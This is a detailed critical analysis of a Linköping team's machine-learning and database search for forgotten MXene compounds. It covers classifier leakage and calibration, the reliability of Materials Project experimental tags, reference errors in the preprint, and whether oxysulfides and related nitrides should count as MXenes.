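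Hypothetical MXenes are easy to generate. Placing each of the filter's 33 metals and nine surface elements around a core of carbon or nitrogen gives 561 three-element formulas, without counting different ways of stacking the sheets. Other groups have calculated similar numbers of MXenes. *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes* (2026) covers 1,040, about twenty times the number that Downes and colleagues counted as made. Those structures would not have suited the Linköping team because they are single sheets with no surface atoms.

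The team needed the classifier to recognize a shape, and calculated examples work as well as real ones for that. But structures made by swapping elements in one template closely resemble each other, so 500 of them contain much less independent information than 500 crystals that chemists measured separately. They may also lack the distortions found in real compounds.

Because the classifier was trained on calculated structures, a high score also doesn't show whether a compound can be made. *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes* found all 1,040 of its sheets thermodynamically inaccessible under equilibrium conditions. Bare sheets are an extreme case, but the descriptors in the Linköping search contain no energies, so a stable crystal and an unstable one with the same geometry would get the same score.

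### Whether candidates were also training examples

The Materials Project and OQMD are likely sources of calculated MXenes for the training set, and they also supplied the candidates, so some of the 541 candidates may have been in the training set. Such overlap, known as data leakage, makes a model look better than it is because the model was trained on the right answers for some of the cases it scores.

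The effect on a Random Forest is easy to work out if the trees are fully grown. About 63 per cent of the trees will have had a given training structure in their samples, and all of those will return the label it came with. A MXene example therefore starts with a score of about 0.63, and only the other 37 per cent of the trees make a real prediction. If p is the share of those that classify it as a MXene, its score is

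score = 0.63 + 0.37p

The same published score can thus reflect very different levels of support:

| Published score | Support from trees that had not used the structure, if it was a MXene training example |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% |
| 0.86 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 86% |

If the compound was not in the training set, its support is the published score. A training example could pass the 0.8 cut-off even if most of the trees not trained on it rejected it. The main text does not list the training structures, and the published scores don't show whether a compound was among them, since all the scores are high enough to fit either case. Out-of-bag scores would remove the problem because they exclude every tree trained on the structure being scored.

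Leakage in the other direction would do more harm to a search for forgotten compounds. If the team drew its counterexamples from the same databases, a few unrecognized MXenes could have been labelled "other". About 63 per cent of the trees would then return the wrong label for such a compound, so its score could not rise above roughly 0.37, and the search would miss it. Some methods avoid this by treating the counterexamples as unlabelled instead of negative. With an ordinary Random Forest, someone has to check the layers in each counterexample, or at least in each one with a 2:1:2 ratio.

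### What a model probability means

Half of the training examples were MXenes, and a model trained on such a set has that proportion built into its scores. If MXenes are rarer among the candidates, a score of 0.8 overstates the chance that a candidate is one. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. For a score s and a true share q of MXenes among the candidates, the corrected odds are

s/(1 − s) × q/(1 − q)

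A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If only one candidate in ten is a MXene, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent.

| Score | If 10% of candidates are MXenes | If 25% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.86 | 41% | 67% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 86% | 95% |

The correction assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mixture, and that MXenes and other crystals among the candidates resemble their counterparts in the training set. The raw share of trees that classify a crystal as a MXene is often not an accurate probability. If a few trees misclassify a clear MXene, its score falls below 1, so high scores can understate how likely a crystal is to be a MXene. This works in the opposite direction to the effect in the table, and it is impossible to tell which is larger without calibration data.

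The true share of MXenes among the candidates is also unknown. The classifier passed 270 of 541, almost half. If those 270 were all MXenes, the correction would be unimportant, but this count can't confirm the share because it comes from the classifier itself. Drawing 50 candidates at random and working out their layers by hand would give an independent estimate. Until then, the scores are more useful for ranking candidates than as probabilities.

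### The 0.8 cut-off

The number of compounds the search reported depends noticeably on the cut-off score the team chose. A cut-off of 0.9 would have removed nine of the 38 unrecognized compounds in the preprint, as well as Y₂CF₂, and a cut-off of 0.95 would have removed 16 of the 38.

It is harder to tell what a lower cut-off would have added, because the list contains only compounds that passed. Nine of the 38 scored between 0.8 and 0.9, so there were probably others just below 0.8. Chance also affects which compounds near the cut-off pass. If the forest had 500 trees, regrowing it from the same data with new random draws would typically shift a score of 0.8 by about 0.02 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/500), so candidates between roughly 0.78 and 0.82 could fall on either side. Y₂CF₂, at 0.860, is well above this range.

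Wrongly rejecting a MXene is worse than wrongly accepting another crystal, because the rejected MXene disappears from the search, while the accepted crystal only takes up the time needed to examine its structure and look up its history. This is a reason to set a generous cut-off, which would have been practical here. Even with no classifier, the team would have had 541 structures to examine, only about twice the 270 it kept. The time saved by the classifier would matter more in a larger search, such as one that admitted more elements or thicker sheets.

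The descriptors don't include whether anyone has made a crystal, so the scores could not show which of the 270 remaining compounds have been made and which have only been calculated.

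## Checking which candidates had already been made

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues then checked which of the 270 candidates had already been made. They first kept the 33 with an experimental tag, which databases use to mark compounds that physically exist. They then searched the literature and added 17 that chemists had made but the databases had not tagged. They judged that 38 of these 50 compounds had never been recognized as MXenes. These counts come from the August preprint.

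### How an entry gets its tag

In the Materials Project, the tag is a yes-or-no field named "theoretical". Project staff explained how they set it in a user forum thread, *How is the 'theoretical' tag determined?* A program compares each entry with the structures in ICSD, the collection that supplies most of the measured crystals. If any matching ICSD structure is labeled "experimental", the project treats the entry as a compound that exists. The program checks both the relaxed and unrelaxed structures, because relaxation sometimes changes a structure so much that it no longer resembles the measured one.

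A match in ICSD is not enough to show that a material has been made, because ICSD also contains calculated structures. In *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, the user Peking_jo listed several entries that the Materials Project marked as theoretical even though they had ICSD numbers. Staff replied that ICSD itself labels those structures as theoretical, and that the Materials Project's mark is correct only as far as they know.

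The two values of the tag therefore differ in reliability. A positive tag rests on a particular ICSD record, which someone can look up. A missing tag means only that the program found no suitable match, and this can happen for several reasons even when the compound exists:

- ICSD may have no record of the compound, either because the paper is recent or because it lacks a full structure.
- The record may include partly filled atom positions. At the time of the forum thread, the program did not compare entries with such records. This could explain why Y₂CBr₂ had no tag, since its 1995 source paper reports empty carbon positions.
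- The record may describe a different stacking. The program compares whole crystals, so a measured crystal with one arrangement of sheets would not normally give a tag to an entry with another.
- The software may be at fault. The user robinzyb, in *Errors of determining if materials are experimentally observed*, reported that the website showed the zincblende form of gallium nitride, a common semiconductor, as not observed. It had several ICSD matches and appears in many papers. A staff member thought the cause was probably a bug.

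Because OQMD relies on ICSD too, a compound missing there will usually have no tag in either database.

### The literature search

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues say the tags are missing because literature tags "often lag behind". That fits about half of the compounds they added. Eight of them date from 2019 or later, and one, Hf₂PTe₂, from 2016. But it does not fit the seven compounds in the preprint that were first reported between 1985 and 1995, because a delay of more than thirty years is too long to call a lag. These seven are Gd₂CBr₂, Y₂CCl₂, Zr₂CCl₂, Zr₂CBr₂, Zr₂NCl₂, Ta₂CSe₂ and Y₂CBr₂.

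Four of the seven come from the 1986 paper by Corbett's group. The preprint credits that paper with six compounds. The other two, Sc₂CCl₂ and Sc₂NCl₂, are not among the named additions, so they probably had tags. Since all six appeared in the same article, the difference must have arisen later, in the ICSD records or in the matching.

The preprint reports 17 additions but names only 16. There must be a 17th, because the final list has 50 compounds and 33 plus 16 is only 49. It could be any of the 34 compounds on the list that the preprint does not name as additions.

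After the first step, 237 candidates had no tag. The literature search confirmed that 17 of them, about 7 per cent, had already been made. The preprint calls the searches "targeted" and does not give the number of candidates the team looked up. If the researchers checked mainly the formulas they expected to find, the other 220 could include more that had been made.

Such a search is difficult because older papers often write the formulas in a different order and their titles can be incomplete. The title of the 1986 paper mentions only chlorides, yet the preprint cites it as the first report of the bromide Zr₂CBr₂, so someone searching titles for zirconium bromides would have missed it.

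A second person could help estimate how many compounds both steps missed by searching the literature for all 270 candidates without seeing the tags. Suppose that person found 22 of the 33 tagged compounds, or two-thirds. If they found untagged compounds at the same rate, finding 17 would mean that about 25 exist and about eight were still missing. This estimate would probably be too low, because obscure compounds are more likely both to lack a tag and to escape a search. Without such a test, 50 is best read as a minimum for this set of candidates.

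### The three groups

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues grouped the 50 compounds by their history. The first group contains eight that chemists made after 2011 and, according to the preprint, described as MXenes from the start. Five are carbides of titanium or niobium, and the other three are Ti₂NCl₂, Mo₂CCl₂ and Y₂CF₂.

The second group has four compounds that chemists made before 2011 and later rediscovered. Going by the dates in the preprint, Nb₂CS₂ was rediscovered after 28 years, Ta₂CSe₂ after 32, Zr₂CCl₂ after 37 and Ta₂CS₂ after 52.

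The remaining 38 are the "Treasure Chest". Chemists had already made these compounds, but the team judged that nobody had treated them as MXenes. The oldest are Ce₂SO₂ and La₂SO₂, from 1949, and half of the 38 date from 1969 or earlier. Only Hf₂SN₂, from 2013, and Hf₂PTe₂ are more recent than the first MXene.

Comparing the list with the named additions shows how each group reached the list. Ranges are given because one addition is not named in the preprint.

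| Group | Compounds | From experimental tags | From the literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reported as MXenes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Rediscovered as MXenes | 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Never recognized | 38 | 31 or 32 | 6 or 7 |
| Total | 50 | 33 | 17 |

The tags missed all eight of the recent MXenes, but this mattered little because a group that works on MXenes would know most of them. The tags did identify more than four-fifths of the forgotten compounds, which were the point of the search. Software could therefore have produced most of the Treasure Chest without anyone checking the journals again, although the tags depend on ICSD's editors having read them.

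Of the 38 compounds, 11 have a core of carbon or nitrogen, and the researchers found at least five of these through the literature search: Gd₂CBr₂, Y₂CCl₂, Y₂CBr₂, Zr₂CBr₂ and Zr₂NCl₂. Among the other 27, the only named addition from that search is Hf₂PTe₂. So the compounds found through the tags were mostly ones such as the rare-earth oxysulfides, while the researchers found nearly half of those that a MXene chemist would accept most readily by reading the literature. One reason may be that they looked hardest for carbides with halogen surfaces. Another may be that crystals with missing carbon atoms are harder to match.

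People also had to do the grouping, because neither database records whether chemists regard a compound as a MXene. Someone had to trace each of the 50 compounds to its first report and then check whether later researchers identified it as a MXene. Tracing the first reports was manageable, because the preprint cites only 17 papers for the 38 compounds. The later check is much harder, because calling a compound unrecognized means showing that no paper since 2011 has identified it as a MXene.

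### Compounds that others had already called MXenes

At least five of the 38 appear to be in the wrong group, including Zr₂CBr₂. Wang and colleagues made it by the same vapour method as Zr₂CCl₂, using zirconium bromide instead of the chloride, and called both compounds MXenes. The preprint cites their paper for the rediscovery of Zr₂CCl₂ but lists Zr₂CBr₂ as never recognized.

The other four come from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides*. They heated metals with copper chloride or bromide to form layered compounds such as YCl, which have the double metal layers and halogen surfaces of a MXene but no carbon between the metal layers. Carbon from graphite then moved into the empty positions, forming Sc₂CCl₂, Y₂CCl₂, Gd₂CCl₂ and Lu₂CCl₂, all of which they called MXenes. Their general formula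 for the products also covers Gd₂CBr₂, which would make a sixth misplaced compound.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues knew of this work, since they cite it for another of its products, Er₂CCl₂. Chemists made Er₂CCl₂ after 2011 and called it a MXene, but it is in none of the three groups, so the first group is not a full list of known M₂XT₂ MXenes. Er₂CCl₂ may have had no entry in the databases, or the classifier may have scored it too low.

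The preprint defines the second group as compounds made before 2011 and later reinterpreted as MXenes. All five fit that definition, so the group should have at least nine members instead of four. The preprint also seems to apply its standard unevenly. For Ta₂CS₂, it cites a 2022 paper whose title describes carbo-chalcogenides as a new family of 2D materials. It therefore counts Ta₂CS₂ as recognized even though the compound's rediscoverers preferred another family name, but it doesn't count Zr₂CBr₂, which its makers called a MXene.

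The same oversight affects the preprint's count of 16 metals that were new to MXenes. The count relies on a 2023 review, but in 2024 Fang and colleagues made MXenes with six of those metals (gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium), which leaves ten. Lanthanide MXenes had also become prominent by the time the preprint appeared. On 22 July 2026, *Nature* published a study from the same institute that used the same kind of two-step synthesis, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026).

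These corrections weaken the claim that nobody had recognized the compounds, but they support the team's broader argument. Fang and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported attempting a lanthanide MXene. They cited the 1986 paper for the scandium and yttrium compounds, but not the 1987 report of Lu₂CCl₂ or the 1994 report of Gd₂CCl₂. They had remade both compounds, apparently without knowing it. The database search traced both compounds to their first reports but missed the most recent one.

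### Wrong references and missing compounds

Several details in the preprint's list are inconsistent with the papers it cites:

| Compound | Detail in the list | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₂SN₂ | First reported in 2003 | The reference is a 1969 paper on light from europium-doped Y₂O₂S |
| Y₂SO₂ | First reported in 1969 | The reference is the same paper, which studied a doped version, so the compound itself is probably older |
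| Ta₂CS₂ | First reported in 1970 | The reference is the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues |
| Ti₂NCl₂ | First reported in 2020 | The reference is again the 2023 paper, which presents the compound as new |
| Ti₂CCl₂ | First reported in 2020 | The reference dates from 2019 |
| Nb₂CCl₂ | Selenium on the surface | The formula has chlorine |

Most of these look like slips in preparing the table, and none is a reason to doubt that the compounds exist. Zr₂SN₂ is the most problematic because its reference contains nothing about zirconium. The compound was probably listed because of a tag, in which case an ICSD record should lead to the right paper.

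The attribution of Th₂SN₂ is more doubtful. The preprint credits it to the 1969 paper by Benz and Zachariasen, but that paper's title gives the surface part of the thorium compounds as (N,O)₂, which means that nitrogen and oxygen atoms share the same positions. The crystal they made may therefore have contained oxygen, and the database entry may be a simplified version with nitrogen alone. If so, the list includes a compound that Benz and Zachariasen did not make in exactly that form.

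Other compounds are missing from the Treasure Chest, including Pu₂O₂S. Zachariasen described it in a 1949 paper along with Ce₂O₂S and La₂O₂S, which have the same type of formula and are in the Treasure Chest. Plutonium, oxygen and sulfur were all on the team's element lists, but the databases may have had no suitable entry for the compound, the classifier may have scored it below 0.8, or it may have lacked a tag. If it only lacked a tag, the literature search still had a good chance of catching it, because the compound is in the title of a paper the team cites.

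The 1969 title also covers a uranium nitride with selenium, U₂N₂Se. The formula filter should have accepted this compound, since it allowed the three elements in any order. But the team had listed selenium as a surface element and not as a core element, so its scheme would have treated nitrogen as the core and selenium as an incomplete surface. The team limited its final list to compounds with full surfaces, which may have excluded U₂N₂Se.

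### Why the announcement has 33 instead of 38

Neither the preprint nor the announcement from Linköping University explains why the count of unrecognized compounds fell from 38 to 33. Both give the same number of newly made MXenes.

The *Science* paper has the same title as the preprint but lists 14 authors instead of 12, adding Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen. The preprint's authors all gave addresses in Sweden or Estonia, while the university also mentions colleagues in Finland. The team therefore seems to have added work after writing the preprint, and it could have revised the list then.

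It is easy to find calculations that give 33, and at least four do:

- Experimental tags left 33 candidates. But these cannot be the 33 unrecognized compounds, because they include Nb₂CS₂ or Ta₂CS₂ or both, which the preprint counts as rediscovered.
- The team remade five compounds from the Treasure Chest, and 38 − 5 = 33. But remaking a compound in 2026 does not alter the fact that people had overlooked it before.
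- A cut-off of 0.82 would remove the five lowest scores among the 38. Two of these, La₂PBr₂ and La₂PI₂, score exactly 0.800, although the rule in the preprint requires more than 0.8. But there is no sign that the team raised the cut-off.
- Moving Zr₂CBr₂ and the four chlorides that Fang and colleagues made into the rediscovered group would also leave 33. A referee could reasonably have asked for this correction, which makes it the most plausible of the four. But moving Gd₂CBr₂ as well would leave 32.

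None of these is evidence, because removing any five compounds from 38 leaves 33. The team could instead have dropped eight compounds and added three, for example.

The figure of 33 is more recent and comes from the published paper, so it is the better measure of the discovery's size. The preprint's list is still useful because it gives each compound's name, score and date, while the announcement names no compounds. At least five compounds on the preprint's list are probably not among the 33.

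## Judging whether the listed compounds are MXenes

All 38 compounds in the preprint are MXenes under the team's structural definition, but only 11 have carbon or nitrogen in the core, as the usual definition requires. In more than half of the 38, chemical bonds probably connect neighbouring sheets, so it is doubtful that anyone could separate them. The 16 rare-earth oxysulfides, the largest group, have no carbon or nitrogen in the core and probably have these bonds too. Linköping University did not name the 33 compounds in its announcement, so the counts below refer to the preprint's list.

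### The 38 compounds by date and core element

The formulas in this table follow the preprint, with the core element in the middle.

| First report | Number | Core elements | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2 | 2 S | Ce₂SO₂, La₂SO₂ |
| 1958 | 12 | 12 S | M₂SO₂, where M is Pr, Nd, Sm, Eu, Gd, Tb, Dy, Ho, Er, Tm, Yb or Lu |
| 1960s | 5 | 3 S, 1 P, 1 O | Th₂ON₂ (1966); Th₂SN₂, U₂SN₂, U₂PN₂, Y₂SO₂ (1969) |
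| 1970s | 1 | 1 S | Sc₂SO₂ (1978) |
| 1980s | 7 | 5 C, 2 N | Gd₂CBr₂ (1985); Sc₂CCl₂, Y₂CCl₂, Zr₂CBr₂, Sc₂NCl₂, Zr₂NCl₂ (1986); Lu₂CCl₂ (1987) |
| 1990s | 4 | 4 C | Gd₂CF₂ (1991), Ho₂CF₂ (1992), Gd₂CCl₂ (1994), Y₂CBr₂ (1995) |
| 2003–2016 | 7 | 5 P, 2 S | Zr₂SN₂ (2003); La₂PBr₂, La₂PI₂, Y₂PBr₂ (2007); Zr₂PTe₂ (2009); Hf₂SN₂ (2013); Hf₂PTe₂ (2016) |
| Total | 38 | 20 S, 9 C, 6 P, 2 N, 1 O | |

Only three groups of chemists reported the 11 compounds with carbon or nitrogen in the core, all between 1985 and 1995. Corbett's group reported five. Arndt Simon, a German solid-state chemist, co-wrote the papers on another four, and Thomas Schleid and Gerd Meyer reported the remaining two. Simon also co-wrote the 2007 paper on the three phosphides with bromine or iodine, so his papers cover seven of the 38.

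Of the 20 listed compounds that date from before 1980, 18 have sulfur in the core and none has carbon or nitrogen. The list therefore goes back to 1949 only if compounds with a sulfur core count as MXenes. If a MXene must have carbon or nitrogen in the core, the oldest on the list is Gd₂CBr₂, from 1985.

Sixteen of the 20 sulfur compounds are rare-earth oxysulfides, which combine oxygen and sulfur with scandium, yttrium or a lanthanide. Chemists normally write the yttrium compound as Y₂O₂S, whereas the preprint has Y₂SO₂. Eick reported 12 of these oxysulfides in 1958 and called them "mono-thio oxides", meaning oxides in which sulfur has replaced one oxygen atom. For example, replacing one oxygen atom in yttrium oxide (Y₂O₃) with sulfur gives Y₂O₂S.

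### The five compounds from the 1960s

The five compounds from the 1960s come from three papers, and none of the researchers was looking for sheets. In *Th3 N4 crystal structure and comparison with that of Th2 N2 O*, Benz and Zachariasen (1966) were working out the structure of a thorium nitride, Th₃N₄. They used the oxygen-containing compound, which the preprint lists as Th₂ON₂, for comparison.

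The Materials Project (2020) record supports the preprint's choice of oxygen as the core element of this compound. In this type of structure, each metal atom touches three core atoms and four surface atoms, three in its own sheet and one in the next. In the record, each thorium atom has four nitrogen neighbours and three oxygen neighbours, so nitrogen is on the surface and oxygen is in the core.

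Three years later, Benz and Zachariasen (1969), in *Crystal structure of the compounds U2N2X and Th2(N,O)2*, described the compounds that the preprint lists as U₂PN₂, U₂SN₂ and Th₂SN₂. By coincidence, they used X for the same element that the preprint assigns to the X position. But they wrote the formula with U₂N₂ as the constant part of the crystal, while a MXene chemist would treat U₂X as the core and nitrogen as its covering.

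The preprint's source for Y₂SO₂ is a paper in which Yamamoto, Otomo and Kano attributed faint extra lines in the spectrum of the europium-doped compound to pairs of europium ions. Their interest was typical of the period, when manufacturers used europium-doped Y₂O₂S to produce the red in colour television tubes. Doped Gd₂O₂S converts X-rays into visible light in medical imaging. Chemists never forgot these compounds, though they may have overlooked their resemblance to MXenes.

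Neither the preprint nor Linköping University's announcement singles out a compound from the 1960s. The only early date in the announcement comes from Rosén, who mentioned discoveries made in Germany in the 1970s as a general example. *Wyjęli z archiwum materiały, które przeżyją drugą młodość* (Kowal, 2026), an article on the Polish technology site chip.pl, also dates the forerunners of MXenes to the 1970s. Only one of the 38 compounds, the scandium oxysulfide that a French group reported in 1978, is from that decade, and 19 are older.

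Kowal suggests that earlier scientists missed the potential of these materials partly because they lacked tools for studying structure at the atomic level. This doesn't fit the papers by Benz and Zachariasen, who determined crystal structures but had no reason to think of the layers as separate sheets.

SciTechDaily's *Forgotten Material From the 1960s Is Hiding Something Unexpected* (2026), which appeared in the same month, is unrelated to the Linköping search. It concerns uranium oxytelluride (UOTe), in which Mengke Liu of the University of Texas at Dallas found a twisted, repeating arrangement of atoms linked to unusual magnetism. UOTe's 1:1:1 ratio would have failed the search's chemical filter.

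### Where the layers are in an oxysulfide

Going up through a crystal of Y₂O₂S, the layers are sulfur, yttrium, oxygen, oxygen, yttrium and then sulfur again. The usual description and the MXene description divide this sequence in different places:

| Description | Grouping of the same layers |
|---|---|
| Usual | S [Y O O Y] S [Y O O Y] S |
| Multilayer MXene | [O Y S Y O] [O Y S Y O] |

In the usual description, yttrium and oxygen form slabs, with layers of sulfur between the slabs. In the MXene description, sulfur is the core and oxygen is the surface. The van der Waals gap is then between the two oxygen layers, in the middle of the slab in the usual description.

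Bond lengths show which description fits better. According to the software-written Materials Project entry for Y₂O₂S, every oxygen atom has four yttrium neighbours, three at 2.28 Å and one at 2.31 Å. The three shorter bonds spread sideways to the yttrium layer in the oxygen atom's own sheet, while the longer one runs along the stacking direction to a yttrium atom in the next sheet.

In Y₂O₂S, the bond across the supposed gap is only about 1 per cent longer than the bonds within the sheet. In Y₂CCl₂, the distance across the gap is 4.77 Å. The software therefore describes Y₂O₂S as three-dimensional. It describes the oxysulfides of dysprosium, neodymium and ytterbium the same way, and in all three each oxygen atom bonds to four metal atoms.

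The Materials Project describes Gd₂CCl₂, a carbide on the preprint's list, as two-dimensional sheets in which each chlorine atom has only three metal neighbours, all in its own sheet. The record for Lu₂CCl₂, another carbide on the list, is similar, but with three sheets in each unit cell instead of one. Software had already labelled both structures "MAX Phase-like", meaning that they resemble the parent compounds of MXenes.

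A classifier based on geometry could easily miss this difference in bonding, because the oxysulfide does have a space between its oxygen layers. The cell edge of Y₂O₂S is about 3.8 Å, so each of the three shorter bonds reaches 3.8/√3 ≈ 2.19 Å sideways. Its vertical part is

√(2.28² − 2.19²) ≈ 0.6 Å

The oxygen layer is therefore about 0.6 Å above the yttrium layer of its own sheet, and the next sheet's oxygen layer is 2.31 Å above that same yttrium layer. The two oxygen layers are thus about 1.7 Å apart, compared with 1.30 Å for the fluorine layers of Y₂CF₂. By this spacing alone, the oxysulfide looks more like a stack of separate sheets than Y₂CF₂, the known MXene, does.

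The scores in the preprint give no sign that the classifier separated oxysulfides from carbides. The 16 oxysulfides have an average model probability of 0.953, and the nine carbides average 0.925. Sc₂CCl₂, which other chemists have made and called a MXene, scored only 0.802. The oxysulfides' high scores don't support the wider definition either, because the team decided which training examples to label as MXenes.

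### Why the core element affects the gap

The choice of core element also affects how strongly the sheets hold together. In a simple ionic picture, the two yttrium atoms in the formula give up six electrons. A carbon core takes four, leaving one for each of two halogen atoms on the surface. A sulfur core takes only two, so each surface atom has to take two, as oxygen does. Two thorium atoms give up eight electrons, so with a sulfur core each surface atom takes three, as nitrogen does.

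Surface atoms with more charge attract the metal across the gap more strongly. A rule of thumb based on the chemist Linus Pauling's work roughly estimates this attraction by dividing each negative atom's charge equally among its bonds to metal atoms. In one unit cell, two surface atoms face each other across the gap, so if each has one bond to the other sheet, the total bond strength across the gap is twice that of one bond.

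| Compound | Surface atom (charge) | Metal neighbours in own sheet | Metal neighbours in next sheet | Strength of each bond | Total across the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gd₂CCl₂ | Cl (1−) | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Y₂CF₂ | F (1−) | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Y₂O₂S | O (2−) | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Th₂SN₂ | N (3−) | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 |

The bond strengths are consistent with the charges on the metals. In Y₂O₂S, for instance, an yttrium atom has four bonds of strength 1/2 to oxygen and three of strength 1/3 to sulfur, which add up to its charge of +3.

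Splitting Y₂O₂S between the oxygen layers would break bonds with a total strength of 1 per cell. Splitting it beside a sulfur layer would break three yttrium–sulfur bonds, also with a total strength of 1, so the crystal has no obvious weak point. In Th₂SN₂, the total is 1.5 at the supposed gap but only 1 beside the sulfur. By this measure, the thorium compound would break more easily inside the MXene "sheet" than between sheets.

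The actinide compounds look just as firmly joined when judged by bond lengths instead of charges. According to the Materials Project, the one thorium–nitrogen bond that crosses the gap in Th₂SN₂ is 2.38 Å long, and the three within the sheet are 2.39 Å. In U₂SN₂, the Materials Project (2020) gives 2.27 Å for all four bonds.

The totals in the table put the chloride and the fluoride in the same order as the separation energies Druffel and colleagues calculated, although the totals are not energies and real bonds are less ionic than the rule assumes. An oxysulfide would probably need even more energy to separate than the fluoride.

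The hafnium compound Hf₂SN₂ is even harder to describe as a stack of weakly held sheets. In its 2013 source paper, *Topochemical Cross-Linking of the [Hf₂N₂] Layers with Sulfur in α-HfNBr*, Zhang, Yoshikawa and colleagues started from a layered bromide and used sulfur to link its hafnium–nitrogen layers. In the preprint's scheme, this linking sulfur is the core of the sheet. The Materials Project structure for this composition also has nitrogen bonded to four hafnium atoms, three at 2.12 Å and one at 2.17 Å.

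### Whether anyone could separate the sheets

Chemists can sometimes make sheets from materials with strong bonds between layers. MAX phases have no van der Waals gap either, but etching separates their slabs by removing the whole layer of A atoms that connects them. An oxysulfide has no such layer at the supposed gap, because the metal and oxygen atoms of neighbouring sheets bond directly to each other. An etchant that removed the sulfur would destroy the core of the proposed MXene and leave yttrium–oxygen slabs.

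The lithium treatment that separated Ti₂CCl₂ would probably not work on Y₂O₂S. Butyllithium supplies lithium ions and electrons, and the crystal has to accept both. Titanium can take extra electrons fairly easily, but the yttrium in Y₂O₂S is already at its normal charge of 3+ and does not readily take electrons back. Replacing the surface atoms with larger ones can also widen the gap between layers, but charge is an obstacle here too, because two bromine atoms take only two electrons, while the two oxygen atoms they would replace take four.

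Someone might still grow a single O–Y–S–Y–O sheet directly on a surface, without splitting a crystal. Its charges would balance, although each oxygen atom would have three metal neighbours instead of four. A stable sheet would be good evidence for the team's wider definition. The main text of the preprint reports no attempt to make one and no delamination of any of the 38 compounds.

### The case for a structural definition

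One advantage of the team's structural definition is that it follows common practice. Chemists often name a family of crystals after one compound and then extend the name to others with the same structure. Perovskite was originally a mineral of calcium, titanium and oxygen, but the name now also covers the lead halides in experimental solar cells. Y₂CF₂ and Y₂O₂S have the same space group and have their atoms in corresponding positions, but a definition based on composition puts them in different families.

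The limits on composition have also changed before. In *新型二维材料镧系MXene首次合成*, a Chinese news report on the lanthanide compounds described in *Nature* in July 2026, 夏 and 黄 (2026) give the usual definition of a MXene. That definition does not clearly include lanthanides, but they still call the new compounds MXenes. The order of the layers seems to have mattered more than the metal's place in the periodic table. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the core.

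A broad definition can also help researchers find ideas for experiments. According to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, earlier attempts to put sulfur or phosphorus in the core of titanium MXenes mostly left these elements on the surface. The old compounds show that other metals, such as lanthanum and yttrium, can hold them in the core. The team therefore proposes starting with rare-earth metals to make new MXenes with sulfur or phosphorus cores.

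The team has not yet followed this suggestion. When it used the classifier's results to choose what to make, it picked rare-earth carbides with halogen surfaces, and every compound it reports making has carbon in the core. The successful syntheses therefore support extending the range of metals, but not accepting sulfur as a core element.

### The case for a narrower definition

Published definitions of MXenes usually specify their composition. Wang and colleagues, who made MXenes without etching, still describe them as transition-metal carbides and nitrides. The preprint's abstract opens with nearly the same definition, which the search then extends. Of the 11 compounds with carbon or nitrogen in the core, only six also contain a transition metal, counting scandium and yttrium.

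Some specialists use an even narrower definition. Michael Naguib, one of the discoverers of MXenes, helped to classify Ta₂CS₂ in a separate family, the carbo-chalcogenides, even though it has a carbon core. Anyone who excludes Ta₂CS₂ is unlikely to accept Y₂O₂S, which contains no carbon.

Composition alone is a rather arbitrary test, though, and weak bonding between the sheets is a better one. Without a bonding requirement, the structural definition comes close to including ordinary ceramics. The common form of lanthanum oxide, La₂O₃, has the same layout as the oxysulfides, with oxygen in the sulfur position. The team's definition excludes it only by requiring three different elements, which has nothing to do with sheets. Similarly, the MAX phase Ti₃AlC₂ contains the same titanium–carbon slabs as the first MXene, but chemists don't call it a MXene while aluminium still binds the slabs together.

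The expected benefits of MXenes also depend on accessible surfaces. Linköping University describes their thin structure as their most important feature because it gives them a very large surface for their weight, with many reactions taking place between the layers. A crystal whose layers bond tightly to each other has little internal surface that ions or molecules can reach, even if its atomic order closely matches that of a MXene.

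There is no natural cut-off for what counts as weak bonding, and the fluorides fall near the middle of the range. Two compounds on the list, Gd₂CF₂ and Ho₂CF₂, differ in composition from Y₂CF₂ only in the metal, and Druffel and colleagues called Y₂CF₂ only "MXene-like". A strict test would exclude all three.

The narrowest test would count a compound as a MXene only if someone had delaminated it, meaning separated its layers into flakes. This test has a historical basis. *A family of two dimensional conductors comes into bloom*, in Physics Today, recounts that the first MXene consisted of flakes of Ti₃C₂. The test would also settle any argument about a particular compound. But it is too strict as a general definition, because chemists routinely call etched crystals multilayer MXenes before anyone separates them. It would also make a compound's name depend on whether someone had found the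 right solvent to separate its layers.

The number of MXenes on the preprint's list changes considerably with the test:

| Test | Compounds that pass |
|---|---|
| The team's structural definition | 38 |
| Probably no bonds across the gap | 14 |
| Carbon or nitrogen in the core | 11 |
| Carbon or nitrogen in the core, and probably no bonds across the gap | 9 |
| Carbon or nitrogen in the core, and a transition metal | 6 |

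The 14 compounds without bonds across the gap are the nine carbides and nitrides with chlorine or bromine surfaces and five phosphides. Three of the phosphides have bromine or iodine surfaces. The other two, Zr₂PTe₂ and Hf₂PTe₂, have tellurium surfaces and the same layout as the mineral tetradymite. These assignments are based partly on comparison with similar compounds, so calculating separation energies could change the count. These calculations are routine, and running them for all 38 compounds would be more useful than further discussion of the name.

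The phosphides are the best argument for widening the definition because they appear to be true stacks of sheets with the right order of layers, and they fail only the requirement for carbon or nitrogen. The oxysulfides and the similar nitrides of thorium, uranium, zirconium and hafnium seem to have the same order of layers as MXenes but not separable sheets. "MXene-like", a term the preprint often uses, is a fair description of them.

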